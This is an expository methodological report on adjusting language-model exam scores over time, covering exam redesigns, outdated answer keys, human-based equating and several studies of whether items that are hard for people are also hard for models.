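Reweighting is enough if only the shares of topics and question types have changed, and each topic and type has at least a few dozen items in each version of the exam. If a small topic has been added or dropped, the simplest solution is to score all years on the topics they share and label the line accordingly.

For larger changes, the researcher should run several models, both weak and strong, on the last exam in the old version and the first in the new one. Any difference between a model's two scores then comes from the exams or from chance. The range of models matters because the LSAT change would have affected ChatGPT and GPT-4 by different amounts. The chart can then show the old and new lines side by side for the models tested on both versions.

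If the two versions share too little, or no model can sit both, the old line should end and a new one should start, with a visible gap between them. Exam bodies sometimes mark breaks in a similar way. According to its magazine, The Bar Examiner, the National Conference of Bar Examiners wanted a scale for the redesigned US bar exam that nobody would confuse with the old one. The old scale ran from 0 to 400, and the new one runs from 500 to 750.

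### Accountancy, law and Korea's killer questions

The exam that people must pass to become a certified public accountant (CPA) in the US changed in January 2024. All candidates used to take the same four sections. They now take three core sections (auditing, financial accounting, and taxation and regulation) and choose a fourth from business analysis, information systems and tax planning. The accountants' institute that develops the exam lists new material on computer security and personal financial planning, and more on data and technology throughout (AICPA, 2023).

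A model therefore has three possible overall CPA scores, depending on which optional section it takes, and switching from a weak section to a strong one would look like progress. The best approach is to end the overall trend line in 2023 and track each core section separately. The items still need sorting, because the exam dropped its old fourth section and moved the content elsewhere, including to auditing and financial accounting (Baldwin, Hurtt and Hurtt, 2023, *What Changes Are Coming to the 2024 CPA Exam?*).

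The redesign also removed an essay task and ended adaptive testing in the multiple-choice questions. Removing the essay would probably have raised the scores of models like GPT-4, which did poorly on several exams that involve writing. Ending adaptive testing could raise a strong model's raw score, because the model would no longer get harder questions after doing well. This second change wouldn't affect a series based on ordinary practice questions, which are the same for every model.

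The bar exam is a more complicated case because the old and new versions will run side by side until 2028. In July 2026, 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions completed the first NextGen bar exam (NCBE, *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination*, 2026), and 52 jurisdictions are due to adopt it by July 2028. The new exam takes nine hours instead of 12 (NKU Chase College of Law, *Legacy UBE vs. NextGen UBE*).

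NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025) gives 49% of the marks to 120 separate multiple-choice questions, 21% to six sets of questions about a shared scenario, and 30% to three longer tasks with the relevant legal documents supplied. The sets and tasks mix written answers with multiple choice, so writing counts for less than half of the new exam, while essays made up half of the old one, according to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. Some of the new multiple-choice questions ask for two correct options out of six and allow partial credit. If each correct choice earns one of the two points, blind guessing gets 33% of the marks on average, compared with 25% on a question with four options.

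These changes would probably help a model that writes badly or has memorized little law, but do little for one already close to full marks. A single trend line across both exams could therefore show a jump for mid-sized models and no change for the best ones. The old exam's line should end, and a new line should begin in July 2026.

The old exam also changes during the overlap. After February 2026 it stopped testing conflict of laws, family law, trusts and estates, and secured transactions, according to Western New England University. Family law will become a ninth main subject of the NextGen exam in July 2028. If all nine get equal shares, about 11% of the separate multiple-choice questions will be on family law, which earlier NextGen papers didn't test with such questions. A researcher could handle this by continuing the trend line with only the other eight subjects.

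NCBE linked its old and new bar exams through people who took both. More than 2,000 candidates from the July 2024 bar exam took a full prototype of the new exam that October, according to *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). The *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) used their results to help match old pass marks of 260 to 270 with new ones of 610 to 620.

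Converting a model's old score with that table would be a mistake, because the table reflects how people's results on the two exams correspond. A model with an unusual mix of strengths could do much better on one exam than on the other. GPT-4's reported score of 298 is also outside the table's range. But it is worth copying the method by giving the same models practice material from both exams.

South Korea's university entrance exam has changed in a way that doesn't show up in its subject weights. Lee (2026), in *Suneung designed to exclude 'killer questions,' as Korean section deemed easier*, reports that the committee that wrote the exam of 19 November 2026 excluded "killer questions". These are extremely hard problems that require knowledge or techniques from outside the school curriculum. Critics say they favour students whose families can afford private tutors.

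Suppose a mathematics exam has 30 questions, including three killer questions. An older model answers 24 of the 27 ordinary questions correctly and none of the killer questions, so it scores 80%. A newer model answers all 30 correctly. If the examiners replace the killer questions with ordinary ones, the older model's expected score rises to 89% and the newer model's stays at 100%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 11, and there is less room to measure further progress.

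The policy of excluding killer questions is older than the 2026 exam, so the break in the score series belongs at the first exam written under it. Reweighting by subject wouldn't help, because a killer question in algebra still counts as algebra. A researcher could remove the killer questions from earlier exams if there is a list of them or item-level human results to identify them. Otherwise, it is better to run the same models on exams from before and after the change. Excluding killer questions also can't explain every change in Korean scores. Only 3.11% of candidates got the top English grade in 2025, and the examiners then made a particular effort to set English at an appropriate level in 2026.

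### Answers that have gone out of date

The answer key for an old item can also become outdated. The US federal corporate tax rate fell from 35% in 2017 to 21% in 2018, so the key for a 2017 question about the rate is now wrong. The researcher can keep the old key, update it or drop the item.

Suppose the answer key for a 200-item exam has six outdated answers. An older model gives the outdated answer on all six items, a newer model gives the current answer, and both get 160 of the other 194 items right.

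| Treatment of the six items | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old key | 83% | 80% |
| Update the key | 80% | 83% |
| Drop the items | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Keeping the old answer key marks the newer model down for up-to-date answers. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. It trained models on newer medical guidance, and every updated model scored below the original on a set of lung cancer questions with outdated keys.

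An updated answer key suits a hospital that wants to know which model is safest to use today. In a comparison over time, however, older models lose marks for not knowing about changes made after their training. Even new models may not know about these changes. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), clinicians judged separately whether a response recognised that a recommendation had changed and whether it fully incorporated the change. An updated marking scheme for a written exam should make the same distinction, because a model can mention the new guideline and still recommend the old treatment.

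Another option is to put the exam date in the prompt and ask for the answer under the law or guidance in force at the time. This makes the old answer key correct again, but it also tests whether the model can keep different versions of the rules apart. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tests this by offering the current and outdated recommendations as separate options, alongside two that were never right. Researchers can do something similar with old exam items by recording which option, if any, matches the current rules. They can then tell whether an answer that differs from the old key is correct under the current rules.

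Dropping the items is usually best for tracking progress, as long as every model's score excludes them. Dropping them may have little effect on how models compare. When *From Small to Large* dropped 125 items with suspect answer keys, some of them outdated, scores rose by 2 to 3 points but the order of the models barely changed. A chart that used the full set for old models and the cleaned set for new ones would make those 2 to 3 points look like progress.

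Looking for disagreement between models and the answer key is a good way to find suspect items, but the models' answers shouldn't be used to correct the key. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, had an item on rheumatic fever where the key was wrong and 19 of 28 models agreed with the current guideline. On a billing question, eight of nine models gave the same answer, but the primary source showed it was wrong. Someone who knows the subject has to check each suspect item against the guideline or statute and record the date. They should also check some of the answers marked correct, because an audit of only those marked wrong can only raise the models' scores.

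The researcher should repeat the check every year or so, since more answers will go out of date. Questions on tax and drug treatment will probably be removed much faster than those on arithmetic or anatomy, so after each round of removals the researcher should reweight the remaining questions to match the original blueprint.

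## Adjusting for difficulty with the results of human candidates

Two exam papers can have the same mix of topics and question types and still differ in difficulty. Writers can't predict precisely how hard a question will be, and a few awkward ones can change the average score by several points. Exam bodies correct for these differences using candidates' answers. Researchers tracking models can reuse some of this work, but usually only what the exam body publishes.

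### How exam bodies equate their papers

Exam bodies usually adjust for difficulty by putting some old questions, called anchor items, into each new paper. They already know how hard earlier candidates found these questions, so if this year's candidates do better on them, this year's group is probably stronger. The exam body can then work out how much of any change in the overall average comes from the candidates and how much from the new questions.

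*Examining the Construct Stability of the Family Medicine Certification Scale* (O'Neill, Stelter and Wang, 2024) describes how the American Board of Family Medicine, which certifies US family doctors, adjusts scores for difficulty. Its exam has 260 scored items and 40 unscored ones that the board is trying out. The board keeps the difficulty of each anchor item (one reused from an earlier exam) at its earlier value, uses the Rasch model to estimate every doctor's ability, and converts the estimate to a scaled score between 200 and 800. Because the pass mark was set on this scale, at 380 in the years studied, a doctor who got harder questions needed fewer correct answers to pass.

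Suppose different groups of candidates sit papers A and B, which have some anchor items in common:

| | Paper A's candidates | Paper B's candidates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | 65% | 69% | +4 |
| Whole paper | 65% | 66% | +1 |

Paper B's candidates did 4 points better than paper A's on identical questions, so they would probably have averaged about 69% on paper A. They averaged 66% on paper B, which makes it about 3 points harder, even though its overall average was a point higher than paper A's.

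Adding 3 points to every model's score on paper B would be a mistake, because a model with 98% would end up with 101%. It is better to make the correction in log-odds. The candidates' log-odds rose by 0.18 on the anchor items (from 0.62 to 0.80) but by only 0.04 on the whole paper, so the paper's difficulty rose by 0.14. Adding 0.14 to a model's log-odds on paper B gives its expected score on paper A:

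| Score on paper B | Equivalent score on paper A |
|---|---|
| 66% | 69% |
| 85% | 86.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% |

The correction is much smaller for strong models, which get most of the questions right on either paper. (This calculation treats each group of candidates as one average person, which slightly understates the change if their abilities vary a lot. Exam bodies avoid the problem by fitting the Rasch model to individual answers.)

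The method assumes that the anchor items stay equally hard. If candidates from the first sitting post them online, the next group will do better on them without being any stronger. In the example, if leaks explained 2 of the 4 points, paper B would be 1 point harder, not 3. Events outside the exam can have the same effect. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain that US pupils found easier over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because they had learned more science. A question can also become harder as its content becomes outdated.

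Exam bodies check for this by comparing each anchor item's old difficulty with the value they would get from the new answers. The family medicine board calls the difference "displacement". If it is too large, the board stops using the item as an anchor and estimates its difficulty again. In 1994, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US school survey, treated only three of the 195 items in its long-term reading test as new because they seemed to be working differently, according to Haertel (2016) in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*.

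The anchor items also have to resemble the rest of the paper. If they are mostly about pharmacology, and medical schools have improved only their pharmacology teaching, the new candidates will look stronger than they are. The paper also needs enough anchor items. Suppose each one gets easier or harder by about 8 points between papers, independently of the others. With 20 anchor items, the comparison of the two groups has a standard error of 8/√20, or 1.8 points, however many people sit the exam. Errors can also build up over a long series. If every paper is linked only to the one before, and each link has an independent error of 1 point, the typical error after nine links is 3 points.

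### What an outsider can use

Exam bodies usually keep their anchor items secret so that they can use them again, which means that outsiders can't repeat the calculation. They have to rely on the figures that the exam body releases:

| Published figure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Table converting raw scores to equated scaled scores | Difficulty at every level of score | Applies only to the complete paper |
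| Item statistics | Which questions people found hard | Comparing years requires shared items or similar candidates |
| Average score | Difficulty and candidates' ability combined | Changes when different people sit the exam |
| Pass rate | The same combination, near the pass mark | Also changes when the pass mark moves |
| Pass mark | Depends on how the exam body sets it | Says little about difficulty for the strongest exam-takers |

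A conversion table is the best of these because the exam body has already done the equating. If 140 correct answers out of 200 give a scaled score of 500 on paper A, and 134 give 500 on paper B, then paper B is 3 percentage points harder at that level. The researcher can use the table to convert each model's raw score to a scaled score and plot that.

The scaled scores must come from equating, though. T-scores, such as those Japanese schools use, are unsuitable because they depend on who else took the exam.

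Conversion tables also can't be used directly if the researcher has dropped some of the questions. For example, a model that got 120 of 150 text questions right has no raw score out of 200 to look up. One solution is to use the table to calculate the change in difficulty in log-odds, then apply it to the text questions, assuming their difficulty changed as much as that of the rest of the paper.

Item statistics, which give the percentage of candidates who got each question right, let a researcher compare models and people on the same questions. If the models answered only the text questions, and people averaged 70% on those but 66% on the whole paper, the researcher can use 70% as the human result. Item statistics are less useful for comparing different years, because a question that 60% of people got right in 2024 may be easier than one that 60% got right in 2025, if the 2025 candidates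 were stronger.

Repeated questions solve this problem when the exam body identifies them. NAEP originally published the percentage of pupils who got each question right and averages for groups of questions. Haertel explains that these averages were hard to compare between rounds because NAEP released some questions after each round and replaced them. Statisticians later extended the mathematics scale back from 1977–78 to 1972–73 using the questions that pupils had answered in both rounds. They converted the percentage correct on each question to log-odds and fitted lines to the results. An outsider with statistics for each question and a list of repeated questions could do much the same.

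Most researchers will have only averages and pass rates, which are not enough to adjust for difficulty. If the average falls from 65% to 62%, the paper may be 3 points harder or the candidates may be weaker. Average scores on the SAT, a US university admission test, fell every year from 1964 to the mid-1970s. Statisticians later compared the test-takers with national samples of school pupils and found that most of the fall came from a change in who took the test. The number of test-takers had more than doubled as more people went to university. A researcher who attributed the fall to harder papers would have wrongly adjusted later scores upwards.

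If we plot one line that assumes the candidates never changed and another that assumes the papers never did, the truth may not lie between them. In the example with papers A and B, the first assumption implies that paper B was 1 point easier than paper A and the second that it was equally hard, but it was 3 points harder. The change in difficulty and the change in candidates had opposite effects on the average and mostly cancelled out.

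Average scores are more useful if there is evidence that the candidates have stayed similar. The researcher can check how many people sat the exam, how many were retaking it, and whether the entry requirements changed. The average for first-time candidates from the same country's universities is usually better than the average for all candidates. If other evidence suggests that this group's ability changes by no more than a point a year, its average will measure the paper's difficulty to within about a point.

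Pass rates contain less information and can make small changes in scores look large. Suppose the pass mark is always 60%, and candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the average falls from 65% to 62%, the pass rate falls from 69% to 58%. A researcher who knows the spread of scores can convert the 11-point fall in the pass rate to a 3-point fall in the average, but still won't know whether a harder paper or weaker candidates caused it.

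### What a pass mark shows about difficulty

Some exam bodies ask experts to set the pass mark for each paper. In the commonly used Angoff method, the experts imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to pass and estimate the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The average of these estimates becomes the pass mark. If it is 62% on paper A and 59% on paper B, the experts think paper B is 3 percentage points harder for a borderline candidate. Unlike the average score, this pass mark doesn't depend on how strong the candidates are, so it can help separate a harder paper from a weaker group of candidates.

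Experts setting a pass mark can be wrong about which questions people will find hard, and a new panel may have a different idea of what "just good enough" means. A pass mark carried over from an earlier exam by equating is better evidence because it relies on candidates' actual answers. But both kinds of pass mark reflect difficulty only near the pass mark, and a good model may score 30 points above it. An exam with more very hard questions and more very easy ones could have the same pass mark as last year's and still be harder for the best models.

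When an exam body sets the pass mark by quota, a change in the mark could reflect either the paper's difficulty or the candidates' ability. If there are 2,000 training places, for example, the pass mark is the 2,000th-best candidate's score. If every candidate improves by 4 points and the paper is no easier, the pass mark rises by 4 points. Someone who took this rise as a sign of an easier paper would lower the models' adjusted scores because the candidates had improved.

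A fixed pass mark, like the 60% overall that Korea's medical licensing exam required in 2022 and 2023, gives no information about changes in difficulty. The 7-point rise in the pass mark for Japanese physicians between 2021 and 2024 could mean that the papers got easier or, if the pass mark depends on how candidates do, that the candidates got stronger. The researcher has to read the rules for setting the pass mark to find out. A pass rate that hardly changes while the pass mark moves may indicate a quota, although equating would produce the same pattern if the candidates' ability was very steady.

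### The reading scores that fell too fast

Even an exam body with secret anchor items and expert statisticians can get equating badly wrong. NAEP tests national samples of pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell sharply among 17-year-olds, fell less among 9-year-olds and rose slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe: "This is posing a real mystery here for us."

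Lapointe had good reasons to distrust the results. Reading ability in a whole country rarely changes much in two years, and the 13-year-olds' scores and the scores in other subjects looked normal. Test publishers and state officials told NAEP staff that their own tests had shown no similar declines. The staff looked into the statistics, the sampling and the types of question, but none of these explained the fall. They also considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger had upset some of the pupils who took the test that day, but that didn't explain it either.

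In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They couldn't rule out NAEP's changes to the test's procedures, and the existing data weren't enough to estimate the effect of those changes.

A separate panel of 15 experts, led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University, also blamed the procedures. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reports that pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the school year and answered more questions about their background. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and the panel thought the changes might have hurt weaker pupils most. It suggested that the 1984 average for 17-year-olds might have been too high as well, because school reforms had temporarily caused more pupils to drop out. One member, the reading researcher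 Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics might have harmed weaker 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that what schools teach doesn't change fast enough to explain such a large fall.

To settle the question, NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to similar groups of pupils in 1988, so any difference in results had to come from the tests. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that the new analysis found only a slight decline between 1984 and 1986, this time at all three ages, and a return to the 1984 level by 1988. Most of the original fall had probably come from asking the old questions in a different context.

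The questions were the same, but they appeared in different places in the booklets and next to different questions. A question near the end of a test can be harder because pupils are tired or short of time. NAEP's *Context Effects* names both time pressure and the change in context as parts of the problem. The equating treated the questions as equally hard in both years, so worse results on them looked like a drop in pupils' ability.

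The experiment didn't show exactly how much each change contributed. NAEP still refused to publish the 1986 results alongside the others, and Haertel wrote nearly 30 years later that the reasons may never be fully understood. Changes in question order don't always matter. *A Comparison of the Effects of Random Versus Fixed Order* describes a US Marine Corps experiment in which classes took a computer test with questions in fixed or random order, and the order made a very small difference at most.

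The 1990 analysis concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP then kept a separate long-term test with the same booklets and procedures each time, while its main test could change as school teaching changed. When NAEP updated the long-term test in 2004, it ran the old and new versions side by side, and the results differed by only a few points. *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens* (Mahnken, 2026) reports a 4-point gain for 9-year-olds since 2022, so even a difference that small, if unnoticed, could have hidden or doubled the gain.

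One drawback of the rule, as Shepard (2022) argues in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, is that a test that never changes can miss real progress in skills that schools have only recently begun to teach. She recommends small, frequent updates and prioritises comparisons between neighbouring rounds over comparisons across many decades.

The 1986 results also show a problem with using human averages to adjust models' scores. Suppose an exam body cuts the time limit, and the human average falls by 3 points on equally hard questions. A model that answers each question separately, with no time limit, isn't affected. Raising its score because the exam seems harder would give it credit for time pressure it never faced. Before using human averages, researchers should therefore check whether the exam body has changed the time limit, the order of the sections or the number of questions.

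### When the same questions change places

The family medicine board has since tested the effect of a much larger change in conditions. From 2019, doctors renewing their certificates could answer 25 questions online every three months instead of sitting the one-day exam. They had five minutes for each question instead of 1.3, and could use books, journals and internet searches, but couldn't ask anyone for help.

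O’Neill and colleagues compared the difficulty of 298 questions in the two settings, using answers from 11,497 doctors in the online version. The correlation between the two sets of difficulties was 0.56, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would mean none. Squaring it gives 0.31, so a question's difficulty in the exam room accounted for only about 31% of the variation in its difficulty online. The questions didn't all move in the same direction:

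| Change online | Number of questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 128 | 43% |
| Harder | 60 | 20% |
| No statistically significant change | 110 | 37% |

Two doctors on the board's staff reviewed the questions that had become easier or harder. They could look up the answers to almost all the easier ones within two or three minutes, often by searching for a key term from the question. They found no single reason why the others had become harder, but most described complicated cases that would take several searches and a lot of reading, which is difficult to fit into five minutes.

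It seems odd that extra time and reference books would make any question harder, but the method may be part of the explanation. If searching helped equally on every question, the Rasch model would give the doctors higher ability estimates and leave the difficulties unchanged. A question on which searching helped less than average could therefore appear harder, even if doctors were just as likely to get it right as before. O'Neill and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, so the 20% is best read as the share of questions that became harder relative to the rest.

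The 37% of questions with no significant change probably include some whose difficulty did change. Some of the earlier difficulty estimates came from a few hundred doctors or fewer, which makes a real change hard to detect. O'Neill and colleagues found no significant change in only 20% of the 106 scored questions from the core of the exam, whose estimates typically came from thousands of doctors. Imprecise estimates also lower the correlation, so its true value may be somewhat higher than 0.56. The online group was also unusual, since all its members had passed the exam about ten years earlier and had volunteered for the new format.

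The board solves this by treating a changed question as a new one and estimating its difficulty again from the online answers. This works because thousands of doctors answer each question. A researcher can't do the same with one model's answers, because a single right or wrong answer is very little evidence of how hard a question is.

Both settings involved doctors with similar training answering the same questions. A language model differs from an exam candidate much more than a doctor with a search engine does. The model was trained on far more text than any candidate has read and may recall an obscure fact as easily as a common one, but it can fail on a picture that people find simple. An exam paper that is 3 points harder for people could be harder, easier or no different for a model.

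Suppose paper B replaces 20 of paper A's 200 questions with questions about rare diseases. About 80% of people got the old questions right, but only 50% get the new ones right, so the human average falls by 3 points. A model with an excellent memory gets 18 of the 20 old questions and 18 of the 20 new ones right, and scores 85% on both papers. A correction based on the human results would raise its score on paper B to nearly 87%, although the model had not changed and the two papers were equally difficult for it.

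An error of 2 points hardly matters when scores have risen by 30, but it could easily reverse the order of two models released a few months apart. Over a long series, such errors may partly cancel out if the papers vary at random, but they will add up if the exam keeps changing in the same direction. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that exam boards could write questions that are harder to answer with a search, and say that tools like ChatGPT have made searchable questions a more pressing problem. If a board made its questions harder to search every year, its papers could become steadily harder for models while the results of human candidates hardly changed.

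## Checking whether questions hard for people are hard for models

A correction based on human results is right for models only if an exam paper that is harder for people is also harder for models, and by a similar amount. Otherwise, the correction can make models appear to improve when they haven't. Researchers have compared people and models on individual questions and on whole papers, and have usually found weak agreement.

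### Individual questions

An early test used China's university entrance exam, the gaokao. In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave the June 2024 papers to models released before the exam, so leaked questions couldn't have helped. The 54 teachers who marked the written answers didn't know that models had produced them. The models' marks hardly followed the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, along which human candidates' marks would be expected to fall as questions get harder. Models did about as well on the last question of a paper as on the first, although the last was harder, and their marks varied widely on questions of similar difficulty.

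The Rasch curve had an R² of about −0.2. R² measures how well a curve fits a set of results:

R² = 1 − (sum of the curve's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

An R² of 1 means the curve fits perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average score for every question. An R² of −0.2 means its squared errors were about 20% larger than those from predicting the average. This can happen because the Rasch curve has a fixed steepness and can't flatten to fit the data. A negative value could therefore mean that difficulty had no effect on the models' scores, or that it had less effect than the curve requires. Lei and colleagues also found low correlations between difficulty and score, so the effect was probably small.

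The main weakness is that Lei and colleagues based their difficulty ratings on judgements instead of candidates' results. They combined human annotators' opinions with an Elo system, which ranks questions by repeatedly comparing two at a time. Language models made some of these comparisons. The ratings agreed closely with one another, but they may not match what candidates found hard. The researchers also didn't fit the same curve to real candidates' marks, so we don't know how good a fit to expect from people.

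They partly blame inconsistent marking and report an inconsistency rate of over 32%. But they count a score as inconsistent if it is more than one standard deviation from the average, which is true of about 32% of scores in any normal distribution.

Lei and colleagues reduced the mismatch by replacing the difficulty ratings with the number of tokens OpenAI's o1 produced while reasoning about each question. R² rose from −0.22 to 0.10, so the length of o1's reasoning predicted scores better than the ratings had, but it still explained only a tenth of the variation. This result doesn't show that questions hard for people are also hard for o1.

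Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, had much better human data. For 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's CSAT between 2014 and 2025, they used official error rates based on hundreds of thousands of candidates. They turned the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones so that models couldn't gain by guessing. The human error rate explained 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy from question to question when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned first. The correlations were about −0.52 and −0.42, so models tended to do worse on questions that more people got wrong, but with many exceptions.

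The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. The official error rates cover only the questions worth three or four marks, and leaving out the easiest questions usually lowers a correlation. Candidates in different years and tracks also answered different questions, so a 60% error rate in one group may not mean the same as 60% in another. The best models also made almost no errors to compare. Gemini 3 Pro answered all but two of the 339 questions correctly (99.4%).

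Reasoning models wrote longer answers to questions that people found harder, adding about 102 tokens for every extra percentage point of human error, with a correlation of 0.59. This extra work only partly made up for the difficulty. Reasoning raised accuracy most on moderately hard questions rather than the hardest ones.

Park and colleagues also found models with nearly the same score but opposite patterns of error. One mostly missed questions that people found hard, while another solved the hardest questions and failed on easier ones. A human correction could be reasonable for one and wrong for the other, and we couldn't tell which from their total scores.

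Other studies in mathematics and general knowledge disagree with each other, partly because they measure human difficulty in different ways. *RIDE* (2025) compared the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions with a difficulty scale for human competitions. The correlation was −0.52, which is fairly good agreement, but language models had rated the questions on that scale. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no correlation in most of its datasets, although some of its measures of human difficulty were indirect, such as question length.

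*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 466 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam and 370 from the exam for physician assistants. Both sets came with difficulty figures from real candidates. A question's difficulty for candidates correlated only weakly with whether a given model got it right, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.27 in absolute value.

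These correlations would be far below 1 even for a perfectly typical candidate, because whether someone gets a single question right is partly luck. A candidate who fits the Rasch model exactly and gets 80% of the physician assistant questions right has an expected correlation of only about 0.35. A model's correlation of 0.27 therefore indicates more agreement with people than it seems to, while 0.08 indicates hardly any.

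Agreement on one exam is a poor guide to agreement on another, even within medicine. Nemotron 3 Super, a large model from NVIDIA, had a correlation of 0.25 on the medical licensing questions, among the highest, and 0.08 on the physician assistant questions, the lowest of all.

### Whole papers

A researcher who corrects for difficulty needs to know what happens to the whole paper from one year to the next. The most direct evidence comes from Poland. Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025), in *LLMzSzŁ*, collected almost 19,000 closed questions, mostly from the years 2015 to 2023, from the national exams for schools and trades. They ran the same four models on every year's questions, so the models' ability stayed constant and only the papers changed. These are the average scores on the school-leaving exams in mathematics and biology:

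| Year | Mathematics, people | Mathematics, models | Biology, people | Biology, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 41% | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| 2016 | 31% | 32% | 36% | 55% |
| 2017 | 37% | 36% | 37% | 63% |
| 2018 | 29% | 37% | 32% | 76% |
| 2019 | 39% | 36% | – | – |
| 2020 | 34% | 39% | – | – |
| 2021 | 31% | 30% | 33% | 71% |
| 2022 | 33% | 36% | 43% | 64% |
| 2023 | 17% | 36% | 26% | 77% |

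In mathematics, the human average fell from 41% to 17%, while the models' average stayed near 35%. Jassem and colleagues call the human decline steady, but most of it happened in 2023. In biology, people did worse at the end of the period and models did much better. The human and model averages for the seven years of biology exams have a correlation of about −0.8, so models mostly did better in years when people did worse.

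Suppose a researcher had used the human averages to correct the 2023 mathematics result. The human log-odds fell by 0.88 between 2022 and 2023. Adding 0.88 to the models' log-odds would raise their 2023 score from 36% to about 57%. This would look like a gain of 21 points in one year, even though the models hadn't changed.

This example isn't a fair test of the assumption, though, because the human scores include open questions, which the models weren't tested on. Jassem and colleagues suggest that harder open questions may explain why people's results fell in biology, and the same could be true in mathematics. The average could also have halved in a single year because a different group of people sat the exam. The Polish figures do show how badly the correction can go wrong when the human average and the models' scores cover different questions.

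The models' averages are unreliable too. On the 2015 biology questions, one model scored 95% and another 4%, which probably means that very few questions counted. Few years enter each comparison either. Jassem and colleagues report these correlations between human and model results across the years:

| Exam | Mistral | Llama | Bielik | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower secondary school | 0.93 | −0.13 | −0.44 | −0.70 |
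| Eighth grade | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| School-leaving exams | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.47 |
| Agriculture and forestry | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.73 |
| Mechanics, mining and metallurgy | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

Jassem and colleagues see the correlation of 0.93 as a hopeful sign that examiners could use models to check new papers, but it is based on only five years of data. Two unrelated series of five numbers will have a correlation stronger than 0.88, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20. The table has 20 correlations, so chance alone could produce one that strong. The mechanics results are more interesting because all four models agree, but the human figure for the trade exams is a pass rate, which can change a lot when scores change a little.

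Vietnam publishes better human data for whole exam papers. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the official rules to mark models on the country's 2025 and 2026 school-leaving exams. It then ranked 18 papers by the average human mark and by each model's mark. If people and models found the same papers hard, the two rankings would match. The rank correlation was 0.04 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.02 for a smaller Qwen model and 0.35 for InternVL3.5-8B. For the five commercial models, it was between −0.14 and 0.22.

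Models from different companies did agree with one another. Qwen3.5-27B's and GPT-5.5's rankings of the papers had a correlation of 0.86, so the lack of agreement with people isn't just noise. But with only 18 papers, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

This comparison is mostly between subjects. The 2025 mathematics paper had the lowest human average, 4.78 out of 10, and Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it. People did better in history, with an average of 6.52, but the same model ranked lowest against them in that subject. The averages also reflect who took each subject, since nearly everyone had to sit mathematics and fewer than half as many sat history. Tracking a single exam requires comparing the same subject across years, such as history in 2025 with history in 2026.

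The difficulty of a subject's exam can change substantially from one year to the next. A candidate with a mark of 6 in economics and law did better than 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026. The number of candidates with full marks fell from 1,451 to 2. If the paper became harder for models by a similar amount, marks not corrected for difficulty would be useless for comparing a model tested in 2025 with one tested in 2026.

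Scores by subject can make people and models seem more alike than they are, as results from Brazil's national exam, ENEM, show. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compared human candidates' answers on the 2022 exam with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a Brazilian model. Both people and models did better in languages and humanities than in natural sciences and mathematics. But candidates at every level of family wealth and education did slightly better in mathematics than in natural sciences, while GPT-4 scored 71% in natural sciences and only 23% in mathematics, where guessing would get 20%.

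Locatelli and colleagues doubted that human difficulty was the main influence on the models' performance. They thought question structure mattered more, because the mathematics and science questions often needed several steps of reasoning. Their method made such questions even harder for the GPT models by limiting them to a single output token, which left no room for working. Reasoning models no longer have this limitation, so the pattern of difficulty for a model in 2026 may be very different from the pattern for GPT-4 in 2024. A researcher therefore can't check whether human and model difficulty agree on one old model and apply the result to the whole series.

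### Asking models to estimate human difficulty

Many exam bodies don't publish how people did on each question. Several recent studies have tried using language models to estimate from the exam paper how hard people would find it. But a model that can predict which questions people find hard may not find the same questions hard itself, just as a teacher can often predict which questions a class will get wrong and still answer them correctly.

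In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings with official difficulty figures. The best rank correlation was 0.37. All ten models underestimated the difficulty, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced smaller errors than any model's ratings, but it would not distinguish a hard exam paper from an easy one.

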